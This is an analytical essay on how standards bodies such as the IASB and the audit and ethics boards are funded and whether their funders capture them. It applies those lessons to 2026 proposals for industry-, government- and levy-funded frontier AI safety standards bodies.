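Governments already employ people who could do the most expensive part of an AI safety body's work. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government unit that tests advanced models, has more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of about £66 million, according to a Bloomberg column republished by Mint. The institute has given the same budget figure on its website. According to the column, the British government granted the institute £240 million in 2025, which presumably covers several years.

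The column puts the budget of the institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, at $10 million a year. Congress set aside up to that amount in 2024 to establish the centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute. The centre is part of NIST and can use NIST's laboratories and staff, so the figure may understate its resources. The British budget is eight or nine times that figure, and about equal to the IFRS Foundation's entire income.

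An institute could lend engineers to a standards body, try out draft test methods on real models or provide computing time. Lending five engineers who cost £150,000 each would take about 1% of the British budget. The American centre has much less money, and if a full round of tests cost $1 million, its whole budget would pay for ten a year.

The British institute publishes Inspect, its software for running tests, and anyone can use it for free. Its knowledge of particular models is harder to share, because staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements. AI companies also give it access to their models voluntarily, so it cannot promise a standards body that it will be able to test any given model. Other governments might hesitate to rely on British results, particularly for abilities with military uses, unless institutes from several countries had repeated the tests.

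### When a government stops paying

A government can use taxes to pay on behalf of the many people who benefit from safer AI but would never contribute to a standards body. It can also fund a standard before it has any users, and help people with no commercial interest in the outcome take part.

A government's priorities can change after an election or a budget shortfall, and it may want standards that suit its own companies. For example, a government that provides $6 million of an AI safety body's $20 million annual budget might stop paying after the body adopts a test that a leading model from that country fails.

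With $10 million in reserves, the body could cover the gap for 20 months. If six governments had each given $1 million instead, losing one of them would cut its budget by 5%, and it could probably make do with small savings. Reserves would help less if the government had supplied engineers and computing power, because the body might have the money to replace them but still need a year to recruit people and negotiate access to models.

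Something similar happened to the World Anti-Doping Agency, a private foundation based in Montreal that writes the anti-doping code for most sports. Governments provide about half of its funding and the Olympic movement provides the other half. In January 2025 it emerged that the United States had withheld its 2024 contribution of about $3.6 million after a dispute over 23 Chinese swimmers who had tested positive for a banned drug and been allowed to compete. The parallel is imperfect because the dispute was over how the agency had applied its rules. The withheld money was about 6% of the agency's budget, and the agency kept working. The United States lost its eligibility for seats on the agency's governing bodies until it paid.

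The agency survived because no single government provided much of its funding. A standards body is at greater risk when one country provides a large share, or when a grant comes up for renewal just as a committee reaches its most contentious decision. Governments can reduce the second risk by committing several years of funding before drafting starts, and by making it conditional on deadlines, consultation and accounts rather than on the content of the standard. A legislature can still cancel the money, but only by openly breaking an agreement.

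In the EU, the Commission has more leverage over standard-setters through the law than through its grants. If it disliked an AI standard, it could decline to publish the reference in the Official Journal, and the standard would not give companies a presumption of conformity. CEN and CENELEC could probably replace €2.4 million in operating grants more easily than that legal effect.

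## Whether those who pay shape the standards

Unlike the European Commission, companies and foundations cannot deny a standard legal recognition. Any influence their funding gives them over standards must come from the body's fear of losing the money, or from the access and goodwill that the money brings.

Showing that a funder controls a standards body requires different evidence from showing that the body needs the funder's money, though critics often treat proof of the need as proof of control.

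| Term | Meaning | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | The body would have to cut its work substantially if the payer left | The payer's share of income, the size of the reserves, and the time it would take to find a replacement |
| Influence | The payer's wishes change the content of a standard | The body accepts payers' requests more often than equally good requests from others |
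| Capture | The body serves those it regulates or depends on instead of its stated purpose | Many standards favour the same group, at the expense of the people they should serve |

A standard-setting body's accounts are enough to show that it depends on a payer's money. It is harder to show that the money buys influence over its standards, because a committee may adopt a payer's suggestion on its merits. For example, a company that persuades a committee to drop an unworkable test has influenced the standard without capturing the committee.

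### The argument from payment to capture

The usual worry about private funding has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The body needs the payer's money.
2. The payer can withdraw it.
3. The payer prefers weaker rules.
4. The people who write the rules know this.
5. Therefore the rules are weaker than they would otherwise be.

A body with many funders may not depend on any single one. Each of the four largest accounting firms provides about 1% of the IFRS Foundation's income, so the Foundation could easily survive losing one. However, firms in the same business often want the same things, and losing all four at once would hurt it more.

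A company that owes a compulsory levy cannot stop paying, although its lobbyists can ask the government to cut it. Even a donor that is legally free to stop may hesitate. For example, an accounting firm that ended its support just after losing an argument over a rule would look as if it had been trying to buy the rule.

Payers also want different things, and some may prefer strict rules. Investors tend to want more disclosure and companies less, while auditors may favour rules that are easy to apply because such rules reduce the risk of mistakes. A company that already meets a demanding standard may want to impose it on smaller rivals, which is one reason critics accuse AI labs of forming a cartel. Such a standard would still serve the payer, but it would be too strict.

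A standard-setting body can keep the people who write its rules out of fundraising. At the IFRS Foundation, the trustees raise funds and the boards do not. *Stakeholder and jurisdictional influence over IFRS 10's development* (Teixeira De Freitas, van Zijl and colleagues, 2023) describes this separation as a protection against wealthy stakeholders. But the Foundation publishes its contributors' names, so any board member can look them up, and the trustees who raise the money also appoint the board members.

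Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because giving way to a payer has costs of its own. Suppose a payer provides a share *s* of a body's income, and a strict rule would raise the chance that it leaves by *p*. Suppose also that a weaker rule would cost the body a share *l* of its income, because other funders would lose confidence in it. The body has a financial reason to give way only if

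*p* × *s* > *l*.

If *p* is 10%, a payer that provides 1% of a body's income puts only 0.1% of that income at risk, and the body would be foolish to damage its reputation to protect so little. A payer that provides 98% puts 9.8% at risk. Kabir, in *The IASB standard-setting literature*, similarly argues that a self-interested IASB has to look independent, because its standards spread only if regulators in many countries trust them. He makes an exception for when the board believes its survival is at stake.

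### What Enron wanted to know

In February 2001 Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, was raising money for the new IASB as chairman of its trustees. He asked Kenneth Lay, the chairman of the energy company Enron, for $100,000 a year for five years. Enron's chief accounting officer, Rick Causey, then consulted David Duncan, the Arthur Andersen partner responsible for Enron's audit.

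On 23 February, Duncan emailed his colleagues for advice (full text in the US Senate's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions*, Congressional Record, 13 February 2002). He thought Causey was inclined to agree because Enron wanted more "exposure and influence in rulemaking broadly". But Causey first wanted to know whether the commitment would bring "any formal or informal access to this process", such as meetings with the trustees.

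Enron told the board it would be glad to contribute, but it never did. Enron had collapsed in an accounting scandal by the time the email became public. Accountancy Age's *IASB says it is independent of corporate influence* (2002) reports that the board denied being vulnerable to such donors and said it wanted to disclose their names. IAS Plus' *Tweedie and Volcker testify to US Congress* (2002) reports that Volcker and David Tweedie, the board's chairman, testified before a Senate committee on 14 February.

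The email is good evidence of what one potential donor hoped to buy, but it does not show that the board was offering it. The board had asked Enron and other companies for money, as the Los Angeles Times' *Enron Plan Sought to Shift Blame* notes. The sum was also small. The five largest accounting firms, including Andersen, each gave the IASB about $1 million when it started, ten times what Volcker wanted from Enron each year. The board depended far more on the auditors than on any company like Enron.

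A dispute over stock options is a better test of whether donations weaken rules. Companies often pay executives with options to buy shares, and for years most did not deduct the cost from their reported profits. In the early 1990s the FASB tried to require it. Companies and audit firms fought the plan, and according to Senator Carl Levin's statement in the same Congressional Record, the FASB had to settle for companies disclosing the cost in a footnote to their accounts.

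The IASB took up the question a decade later. Studies that Kabir reviews found that companies again opposed the change, while investors and regulators supported it. In 2004 the IASB required companies to count options as an expense. Both boards were relying partly on business donations when they decided, but only the earlier board backed down. The most likely reason for the difference is that Enron's collapse had made generous accounting much harder to defend.

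### Moving the audit and ethics boards

Two other international boards set rules for accountants. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) tells auditors how to check a company's accounts, and the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes the code of ethics for accountants. Until the end of 2022, both were committees of the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), the profession's global body, which housed them, employed their staff and paid most of their costs.

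Regulators objected to this arrangement through the Monitoring Group, whose members include the World Bank, the European Commission and the international associations of securities, insurance and audit regulators (full list in IESBA, 2026). The group's early options included a partial merger of the two boards, and IFAC put forward an alternative, according to a letter from the IAASB to its stakeholders. The group published its recommendations in 2020. The Public Interest Oversight Board (PIOB), which supervises the two boards' work, welcomed the prospect of standard-setters "constituted and governed independently from the accountancy profession" (PIOB).

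On 1 January 2023 the boards moved to a new non-profit, the International Foundation for Ethics and Audit (IFEA). The PIOB nominates four of the foundation's six trustees and IFAC nominates the other two. Since 2022 the PIOB has also been responsible for choosing the members of the two boards.

The accountants still pay, however. IFEA's *2024 and 2023 Financial Statements* (2025) show that IFAC provided $18.97 million of the $19.30 million in contributions that the foundation received in 2024, or 98%. The Australian Treasury gave the other $332,421 for work on sustainability. If IFAC stopped paying, the foundation's accumulated surplus of $5.2 million would cover less than four months of its costs.

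IFAC and IFEA agree each year on how much IFAC will contribute, and IFAC's board and council must approve the budget that includes this amount. IFAC also supplies IFEA with services such as personnel and finance, for which IFEA paid it $3.5 million in 2024. Part of IFAC's contribution comes from the Forum of Firms, an association of international accounting networks that includes the largest auditors, and that money may not be used to pay board members.

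The PIOB has struggled to find other sources of money. According to the European Commission's *On the activities of the IFRS Foundation, EFRAG and PIOB in 2024* (2025), IFAC's share of the PIOB's funding fell from 64% in 2022 to 41% in 2023 and 26% in 2024. But the PIOB found too few new sponsors, and the six largest accounting networks covered the 2024 shortfall with a one-off payment of €500,000. Together with IFAC's contribution, this brought the profession's share back to about 46%. IFAC planned to make its last payment in 2025, and the Commission warned of another shortfall.

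The reform therefore changed who governs the boards much faster than it changed who pays for them. Investors, banks and governments all benefit from reliable audits, but each has an incentive to let others pay, and only the accountants have a federation ready to collect the money. At the start of 2026 IFAC's chief executive wrote that he was working with the Monitoring Group to merge the PIOB into a reshaped IFEA and to secure funds from outside the profession (IFAC (2026)). The merger would save money but put the PIOB inside the organisation it oversees.

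It is too early to tell whether the new structure has made auditing standards stricter. A fair comparison would need several standards on similar subjects from before and after the change, and the boards often take years to write one.

### What studies of influence have found

The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied the IASB, ISO and the IEC for their book *The New Global Rulers*. They surveyed more than 2,000 firms in several countries and conducted over 200 interviews. In *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011), they conclude that influence depends on whether a country's firms hear about new standards work early and can agree on a single position, and does not simply follow economic power.

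*The Politics of Setting Standards for Financial Reporting*, a chapter of the book, finds that American firms were considerably more successful than European ones at the IASB. They did better because the FASB works much like the IASB and could represent them, whereas Europe had many competing accounting bodies. European firms did better in product standards because European national bodies fit well with ISO and the IEC, while the American system is fragmented.

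*Assessing the IASB* (Büthe and Mattli, 2008) describes in detail a survey of 749 finance executives that was part of the accounting research. Büthe and Mattli drew random samples of listed companies in the United States, Britain, Germany and France, with larger firms more likely to be selected, and more than 20% responded. Executives who had tried to change a standard rated the methods they had used.

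| Method | American firms that found it effective | European firms that found it effective |
|---|---|---|
| Writing comment letters | 93% | 51% |
| Talking to experts in IASB working groups | 86% | 77% |
| Contacting IASB members | 83% | 64% |
| Asking the firm's auditors to represent its view | 65% | 65% |
| Sponsoring research | 60% | 29% |
| Asking a government ministry or agency to act | 36% | 43% |

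More than 90% of the executives surveyed on both sides of the Atlantic thought a firm's size was important. Large firms can afford specialists who follow a project for years, so they may have more influence even if they never donate. The survey had no question about donations to the board, so it cannot show whether donors had more influence than other firms of the same size. It also measured executives' beliefs, and a firm may credit its letter for a change the board would have made anyway.

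Studies of comment letters come closer to measuring actual influence. The IASB publishes draft standards, and companies, auditors, investors and regulators write to request changes. Researchers compare those requests with the final text to calculate how often each group succeeded. Early studies counted a punctuation correction the same as a major technical change. *An examination of international accounting standard-setting due process* (Bamber and McMeeking, 2016) introduced a system that gives important requests more weight. It found that some groups had more influence than others, and that the board accepted American comments more readily than British ones.

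Teixeira De Freitas and colleagues applied the same method to the draft of IFRS 10, which governs when a parent company must include another company in its accounts. They found that no group had much more influence than the others, though the board seemed to favour comments from the United States and Britain. The two studies' findings on British comments differ, which suggests that results from one standard may not apply to others.

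Kabir reviewed 75 studies of the IASB published between 2002 and 2023, 35 of which dealt with outside influence. He found a few cases of undue influence but no evidence that any one group had systematically captured the board. Companies write the most letters to the board and investors the fewest, although the standards exist mainly to inform investors. Klein and Fülbier (2019), whose study he covers, observed that the board and its staff judged letters on pensions accounting by their content, regardless of who had sent them.

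Morley (2016) traced part of a project on company liabilities to a group of board members from English-speaking countries who already shared a view of good accounting. A donor that helped choose such members would have little need to lobby them later.

In *The financing of the IASB*, Larson and Kenny (2011) studied the nationalities and interests of the IASB's donors because the SEC and others feared that donors might have undue influence. They found a fairly small donor base, with substantial sums still coming from individual companies and accounting firms, but also found that the Foundation was addressing many of the SEC's concerns. These findings are evidence about the IASB's dependence on its donors, but even a diverse list of donors does not reveal how the board treated their requests.

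The letter studies test the effect of funding only indirectly, because they group writers by type and country, not by how much they paid. If money bought much influence, accounting firms and large companies should have done clearly better than groups that gave little. The IFRS 10 study compared stakeholder groups and found no large advantage of this kind. It could still have missed a small advantage for individual donors.

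A direct test is possible because the IFRS Foundation publishes both the letters and the names of its contributors. Researchers could use weighted requests to compare contributors with non-contributors of the same size, industry and country. A better test would follow companies that started or stopped paying, since a company's expertise is unlikely to change in the same month as its donation. Neither comparison would detect a rule that the board never proposed because it expected its funders to object. Such caution would have the most effect when the IASB chooses its projects, and Kabir notes that researchers know little about how it does so.

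### Governments that pay also exert pressure

Replacing company money with public money changes who can apply pressure. In the IASB's early years, France was reluctant to contribute when it disagreed with the board's work. *IASB funding* (Williams, 2018) reports that the board called one public funder's stance a "highly worrisome" threat to its independence. The European Commission's contribution fell from £7.1 million in 2012 to £4.2 million in 2017. This shows how much a public funder can cut within five years, though it does not prove that the Commission was punishing the board.

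Williams cites a 2011 strategy review in which the IASB acknowledged a "temptation to provide special consideration" for major donors and noted that an unhappy funder could stop paying. This applies as much to a finance ministry as to a bank.

The Commission was still the largest single contributor to the IASB's work in 2024, with 17% of the total. It also decides whether companies in the EU may use each new standard. If the board gives way to the Commission, outsiders can hardly tell whether it feared losing the funding or the European market. The SEC's warning to the IASB did not involve funding, which suggests that recognition of the standards gives regulators more influence than funding does.

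A public payer's influence may also be proper. EFRAG, a partly public body in Brussels, drafts sustainability reporting standards for the European Commission, which covers up to 90% of the eligible costs of that work. In November 2024 EFRAG finished a draft for small listed companies but held no formal vote, because it was waiting to learn whether EU law would still require the standard. Waiting made sense because EFRAG exists to advise the Commission. An international body that delayed a vote to wait for one government's decision would find it harder to keep other governments' trust.

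### Safeguards and how well they work

A cap limits the share of funding that any one payer may provide. The Commission caps its own grants at 20% of eligible costs for the IASB and 30% for the PIOB. Caps make it easier for a body to do without any one payer, but they work poorly when several payers want the same thing. International accounting networks together provided 14.7% of contributions to the IASB in 2024, although each firm's share was small. A cap also requires enough payers. If a body has only six, a 10% cap would leave at least 40% of its budget unfunded.

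A minimum number of donors addresses the same weakness but is easy to satisfy on paper. The PIOB received 18 monetary contributions in 2024, though three of them made up about 60% of the money. Economists measure concentration by squaring each payer's share and adding the results. The inverse,

*N* = 1 / Σ*s*ᵢ²,

is the number of equal payers that would be just as concentrated. If the PIOB's 15 smaller contributors gave equal amounts, *N* was about 7. If IFAC and the accounting networks count as one payer, because they represent the same profession, it was only about 4. For IFEA it was barely above 1. A rule that set a minimum for *N*, and counted related payers together, would be harder to evade than a simple head count.

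Multi-year pledges prevent a payer from adjusting its contributions in response to each decision, but they are only as reliable as the organisation that makes them. Volcker asked Enron for a five-year commitment in February 2001, and the company was bankrupt by December. A standards body is also vulnerable when its pledges end together, as the IFRS Foundation (2025) recognised when it planned for the end of some of the ISSB's seed funding. Bloomberg Law's *Budget Crunch Hits Global Corporate Disclosure Standard-Setter* (2025) warned that without long-term money the Foundation risked growing corporate influence. If a fifth of the pledges came up for renewal each year, no single negotiation could threaten most of the budget.

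Reserves give a body time to replace a payer that leaves. A reserve *R* lasts

12 × *R* / (*s* × *E*) months

if the payer provided a share *s* of annual spending *E*. In the example of an AI safety body that lost $6 million of its $20 million budget, reserves of $10 million lasted 20 months, which may be long enough to finish a disputed standard. But reserves are hard to build from contributions that barely cover costs. Even in a year of cost cuts, the IFRS Foundation added only £1.3 million to its reserves (IFRS Foundation (2026)).

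When a separate body collects the money, the people who write or apply the rules need not know who paid, as with the British advertising levy. But anonymity also prevents journalists and researchers from checking whether payers receive favours. After the Enron email, the IASB wanted to name its donors. A body could serve both aims by publishing the names a few years later, though board members would probably guess who the largest payers were. A collector can also become a powerful payer. IFAC gathers money from accounting firms and national associations, and IFEA then has to negotiate with IFAC alone.

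Separate funds for each board, as at the IFRS Foundation, stop a donor that cares about one subject from gaining influence over another. They also make each board more dependent on its own funders. The Commission's contribution in 2025 was under 7% of the Foundation's total contributions, but about 16% of those for the IASB, the only board the Commission funds.

Public oversight of appointments matters most when a standards body has few funders, because it can stop them from choosing who writes the rules even if no one else will pay. In 2025 the PIOB approved the new members of the audit and ethics boards on the advice of a nominations committee, according to its *2026 SSB Composition Press Release* (2025). IFAC provided almost all the money but could not have appointed the members by itself. The overseer also needs a secure income. In 2024 the PIOB balanced its budget with €500,000 from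 the largest audit networks, whose work the two boards' standards govern.

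## How proposed AI safety standards bodies would be paid for

Several proposals for a body to test the most capable AI models appeared in the summer of 2026. Under most of them, AI companies would fund the body. Few explained how the companies would split the cost or what would happen if one refused to pay.

### An industry-funded body under federal supervision

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, made the best-known proposal on 14 July 2026, while he was running Google's AI work. He gave up that role in August and is now Google DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

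In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis asks the United States to set up a standards body like FINRA, the private regulator that American brokers fund and the SEC supervises. He writes that its funding should be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry". The money would pay for engineers and the computing power for large-scale tests. The body would write test protocols, work with federal agencies and national laboratories on national security, and eventually build secret tests that developers could not train their models to pass. Its costs would recur because it would update its tests, perhaps every quarter.

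At first, developers could choose whether to share their models, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. This sequence leaves a funding gap, because the body needs engineers and computers to show that its tests work, but no company has to take part or pay until it has done so. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio accepted the pragmatic case for a voluntary start but wanted a precise plan for making the system mandatory. That plan would also need to set a date for compulsory payment.

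Hassabis does not say who besides industry would fund the body, or whether "industry" means only frontier developers or also the companies that supply their chips and data centres. If only developers whose models meet the body's benchmarks paid, the list of payers could change whenever the body revised those benchmarks.

Hassabis told Axios that companies would value being tested because it would show that they were important (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*). That prestige is a selective incentive of the kind Olson described. It might persuade a newcomer to pay to be tested alongside Google, but Google hardly needs it.

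Google had published a similar plan in June. The proposed Frontier AI Regulatory Organization would have industry funding, a federal supervisor and a board of independent and industry representatives, according to Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*.

The White House was already looking for a more orderly approach than its recent interventions. In June, US export controls had led Anthropic to disable its two best models temporarily. Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan. AI companies and Wall Street firms would help set the standards. Banks could also be useful funders, because they fear AI-assisted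 cyberattacks and have less reason than developers to want easy tests.

The administration then circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but the order stalled (The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). An order could have created the body faster than legislation, but only Congress could have imposed a levy on the industry to fund it.

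### A federal agency or an international forum

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a public regulator instead. He compares frontier models to aircraft, cars and drugs, and argues that the United States should model AI regulation on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Under the framework Anthropic published with his essay in June, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in a framework OpenAI had published eight days earlier could not block a release.

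OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has proposed a US-led international forum modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares his plan with those of two other leaders. Each of the bodies they want to copy is funded differently.

| Proposal | What the new body could do | Body it copies | Who pays for that body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Block a release from the first day | FAA | Mostly air passengers and other users, through taxes on tickets, cargo and fuel |
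| Hassabis | Review models voluntarily, and later control access to the US market | FINRA | Brokers, through compulsory fees |
| Altman | Certify countries, companies and safety standards | IAEA | Mostly member states, through assessed contributions |

An AI standards body with the FAA's powers would still lack its income, because chatbots are not taxed as air tickets are. One modeled on the IAEA would require governments to agree on a treaty and a scale of contributions. Altman's proposal would use access to frontier models and markets to make others comply. In economic terms, that access is a club good offered to countries that would otherwise benefit from safer AI without paying, but American companies and the US government would decide who got it.

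A federal agency that relies on Congress for money may also end up as underfunded as the Commerce Department's testing centre. The Associated Press reports in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that the centre has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research.

Congress could let a public agency charge the companies it regulates. The Food and Drug Administration gets nearly half its budget from industry fees, including one for each application to sell a new drug. A fee for each frontier model would work much the same way, and a developer that refused to pay could not release the model. Paying engineers enough would be harder, because federal salaries are far below those at AI companies.

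### The companies' own Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had begun discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called on 12 September for coordination on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later and traced the idea to Hassabis's proposal (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)).

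The three companies originally wanted federal oversight. They went ahead without it after the draft executive order stalled, as The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in late September. The tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan reports that the working group had considered several well-known people for chief executive.

The authority had not launched by early December 2026, but the three companies planning it hoped to launch it by early 2027. They had not published a budget. They had not published a list of members either, so they were the only confirmed participants.

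The plan copies FINRA's structure, but no law would require AI companies to join and pay, as brokers must. Companies would either contribute voluntarily or pay a membership fee, which they could stop paying by leaving. If the three founders paid equal shares and one left, the other two would each have to pay 50% more to keep the budget the same. More members would reduce that risk, but few companies build frontier models.

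Raising the first year's money may still be fairly easy. With only three companies in the group, each knows that the plan could fail without it, and all three want to avoid another sudden government order. The funding would be harder to keep if the authority told one of its founders to delay a profitable model. FINRA can fine a broker that ignores it and still collect the broker's fees, whereas the authority might fail to get the model delayed and also lose a third of its income.

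Some of the authority's planners want it to do testing itself, but the companies have not explained how much it would do and how much it would leave to the auditors it certifies. The more testing it does, the stronger its right to collect money from its members will need to be.

### An auditor for each company

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

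Each company promised four layers of control. It will monitor its models during training and use, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator will then assess the same controls, and an independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The text adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later (The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*).

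On 3 December the administration and the companies set dates. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce how it will implement the controls. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards, and each will aim to have its board committee meet, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

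The US AI accord will bring money into AI auditing, but it does not fund a standards body. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method.

| Question | Separate auditors under the accord | A common body |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the examiner? | The company under examination | The body |
| What does a company's payment buy? | An assessment of its own controls | A share of methods and tests for the whole industry |
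| Can outsiders compare the results? | Only if the auditors happen to use similar methods | Yes, if the body publishes them |
| What happens if one company stops paying? | Its own audit ends | The body must cut its work or charge the others more |

Free-riding hardly affects the separate audits, because no company can satisfy its own commitment with a competitor's auditor. It is a bigger problem for the work that all the companies need, such as editing standards, developing tests and running a secretariat. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, but the accord's four layers include no shared fund to pay for this work. Companies could therefore spend a great deal on auditors and still lack a common definition of a safe model.

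The audits also have a narrower purpose than model testing. The auditor checks whether a company's controls work as the company intended. A company with a lenient threshold for dangerous abilities can have excellent controls and still release a model that a stricter body would stop.

The signatories could turn some of this spending into income for a common body by paying their audit fees into a pool it manages and letting it assign the auditors. The Gujarat pollution experiment used a similar central fund, and its auditors reported more truthfully. Or the auditors could pay the body for accreditation and secret test questions. Either arrangement would require the companies to give up some control over who examines them.

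### Philanthropic money

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, works on how outside auditors should examine frontier developers. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026. By then it had raised $7.5 million of a $13 million target, meant to cover 14 staff for two years. The target works out to about $464,000 a year per employee, including all other running costs. This budget is enough to develop auditing methods, but not to test every frontier model repeatedly.

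A paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, proposes an interim international institution funded by philanthropy. Such an institution could start hiring while governments were still negotiating, and no developer would have to agree to pay for it. But donations would not give it the right to examine models, so it would have to rely on companies for access.

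Donations might also be insufficient, since even the ISSB, which appeals to climate foundations, gets most of its income elsewhere. An interim AI institution would also need a date for governments or companies to take over its funding. Without one, they could wait and let the foundations keep paying, while the foundations might move on to another cause.

Philanthropy is not always independent of the industry either. Jaan Tallinn, who gave to the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, led an early investment round in Anthropic. This does not necessarily bias his grants, but a body that promised to take no industry money would have to decide whether to accept donations from people who own shares in AI companies.

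### A levy on computing power

Mark Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, proposed a FINRA-style regulator for AI in April 2026, before the companies did. His Lawfare article, *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, called for Congress to make every frontier developer join a self-regulatory organisation under a federal agency. The agency would recognise the existing Frontier Model Forum as that organisation, and the developers would pay fees.

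By July, Thomas had changed his mind about who should pay. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes charging the companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. Congress would set minimum and maximum rates as a percentage of spending on computing. The organisation would write its own budget, and its federal supervisor would approve it.

The change is meant to reduce each developer's influence over the regulator. Suppose a developer would owe 30% of a levy on frontier developers but buys only 10% of the computing power covered by the new levy. Its share of the cost would fall to 10%, and because its supplier receives the bill, the developer could not reduce the regulator's income by refusing to pay. The levy would also reach foreign models and models with downloadable weights when they run on American computers.

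The law would need to define carefully who pays. Google both sells computing power and builds frontier models, so it would remain a large payer with a direct interest in the rules. Other developers own some of their data centres, and Thomas does not say whether a company that supplies itself counts as a provider. If not, a developer could avoid the levy by building data centres instead of renting computing power. A broad levy would also charge scientists who use the same computers to forecast the weather, unless the law exempted them.

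The minimum rate is a useful safeguard against sudden cuts like the one the SEC made to the audit board's fee. The supervisor also needs secure funding. Thomas would build it from the Commerce Department's testing centre but does not say how to pay for the enlarged agency. With a budget near the present $10 million, it would struggle to check the work of an organisation whose engineers each earned about $1 million a year, the pay benchmark he uses.

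He argues that Congress has never given an ordinary agency the features that make self-regulatory organisations attractive, such as industry funding and freedom from federal pay rules. This is overstated on funding, since industry fees partly fund the Food and Drug Administration. His argument is stronger on pay, since few legislators would vote to pay civil servants $1 million.

Thomas suggests that, until Congress acts, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, and that federal agencies could buy AI only from companies that comply with approved standards. This would give developers a commercial reason to take part, but it would not create a levy.

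### Separating the standards from the industry's money

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), compare industry-funded testing to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued bonds paid for the ratings. They would divide the work into three parts with separate finances:

- Only money from outside the industry would pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested".
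- AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that develops AI benchmarks.
- Institutions with a record of serving the public would evaluate the models. The RAND Corporation could contribute its experience of classified research, and the Center for Democracy & Technology its knowledge of civil rights.

This division makes economic sense. Writing a specification costs little compared with testing models, but a funder could gain most by influencing it. Foundations or governments could therefore keep companies out of the most sensitive decisions for a modest sum, while the industry paid for the expensive tools that every evaluator needed.

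Nguyen and colleagues do not name who would provide the neutral money, and they do not fully specify how evaluators would be paid. They want companies to make multi-year commitments to provide both funding and access to their models, including models used only internally. Tying the two together would stop a company from paying for the system while refusing to let anyone examine its models. But if the companies' money paid the evaluators, the old conflict of interest would return unless someone else assigned evaluators to models.

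They also want seats for allied governments and public interest groups, and protected funding for assessing effects on privacy and other rights. A body funded only by industry might neglect these assessments, since companies gain more commercially from preventing a cyberattack than from documenting how their products affect privacy.

An article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, proposes replacing the single regulator with several private ones. One for cybersecurity might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks might answer to the health department. The Commerce Department's centre would set the minimum tests and decide which models count as frontier. Public agencies would keep the power to punish companies or block releases, partly because of the constitutional objections that critics raise against FINRA.

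The article does not specify who would pay for these bodies, and the competition it favours makes the question harder. If developers could choose and pay their own evaluators, lenient evaluators would attract more business. To counter this, the article proposes a federal minimum, audits of evaluators by other evaluators, and public measures of performance. These checks would also cost money, and no evaluator would want to pay to be audited.

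Specialised standards bodies might make charges fairer. A company whose model has a single medical use could pay only for the tests relevant to that use. But a developer of general-purpose models would deal with several bodies, each with its own staff and fees, and would probably pay more in total than under a single regulator.

### Whether a standards body would be a cartel

In September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but questions who will write them, who may take part and whom they will protect, according to The Straits Times.

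A fixed fee could give the largest companies an advantage even if the rules were fair. Suppose a round of tests costs each developer $1.2 million. That is 0.12% of the development cost of a $1 billion model, but 12% for a $10 million model. Hassabis's proposal would avoid much of this problem by exempting models below the frontier, including those of most start-ups and universities. Thomas adds that frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing power, so the cost of compliance would not keep out a company that could afford to build one.

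These replies address the complaint about cost better than the complaint about control. A company just below the frontier would have no vote on rules that might bind its next model. Thomas accepts that established companies would want to set the boundary in their own favor, and he would let the federal supervisor set it instead. The planned Standards Authority has no such supervisor, so Gomez's criticism is more serious there. Giving smaller developers seats and publishing the budget would be first steps toward addressing it.

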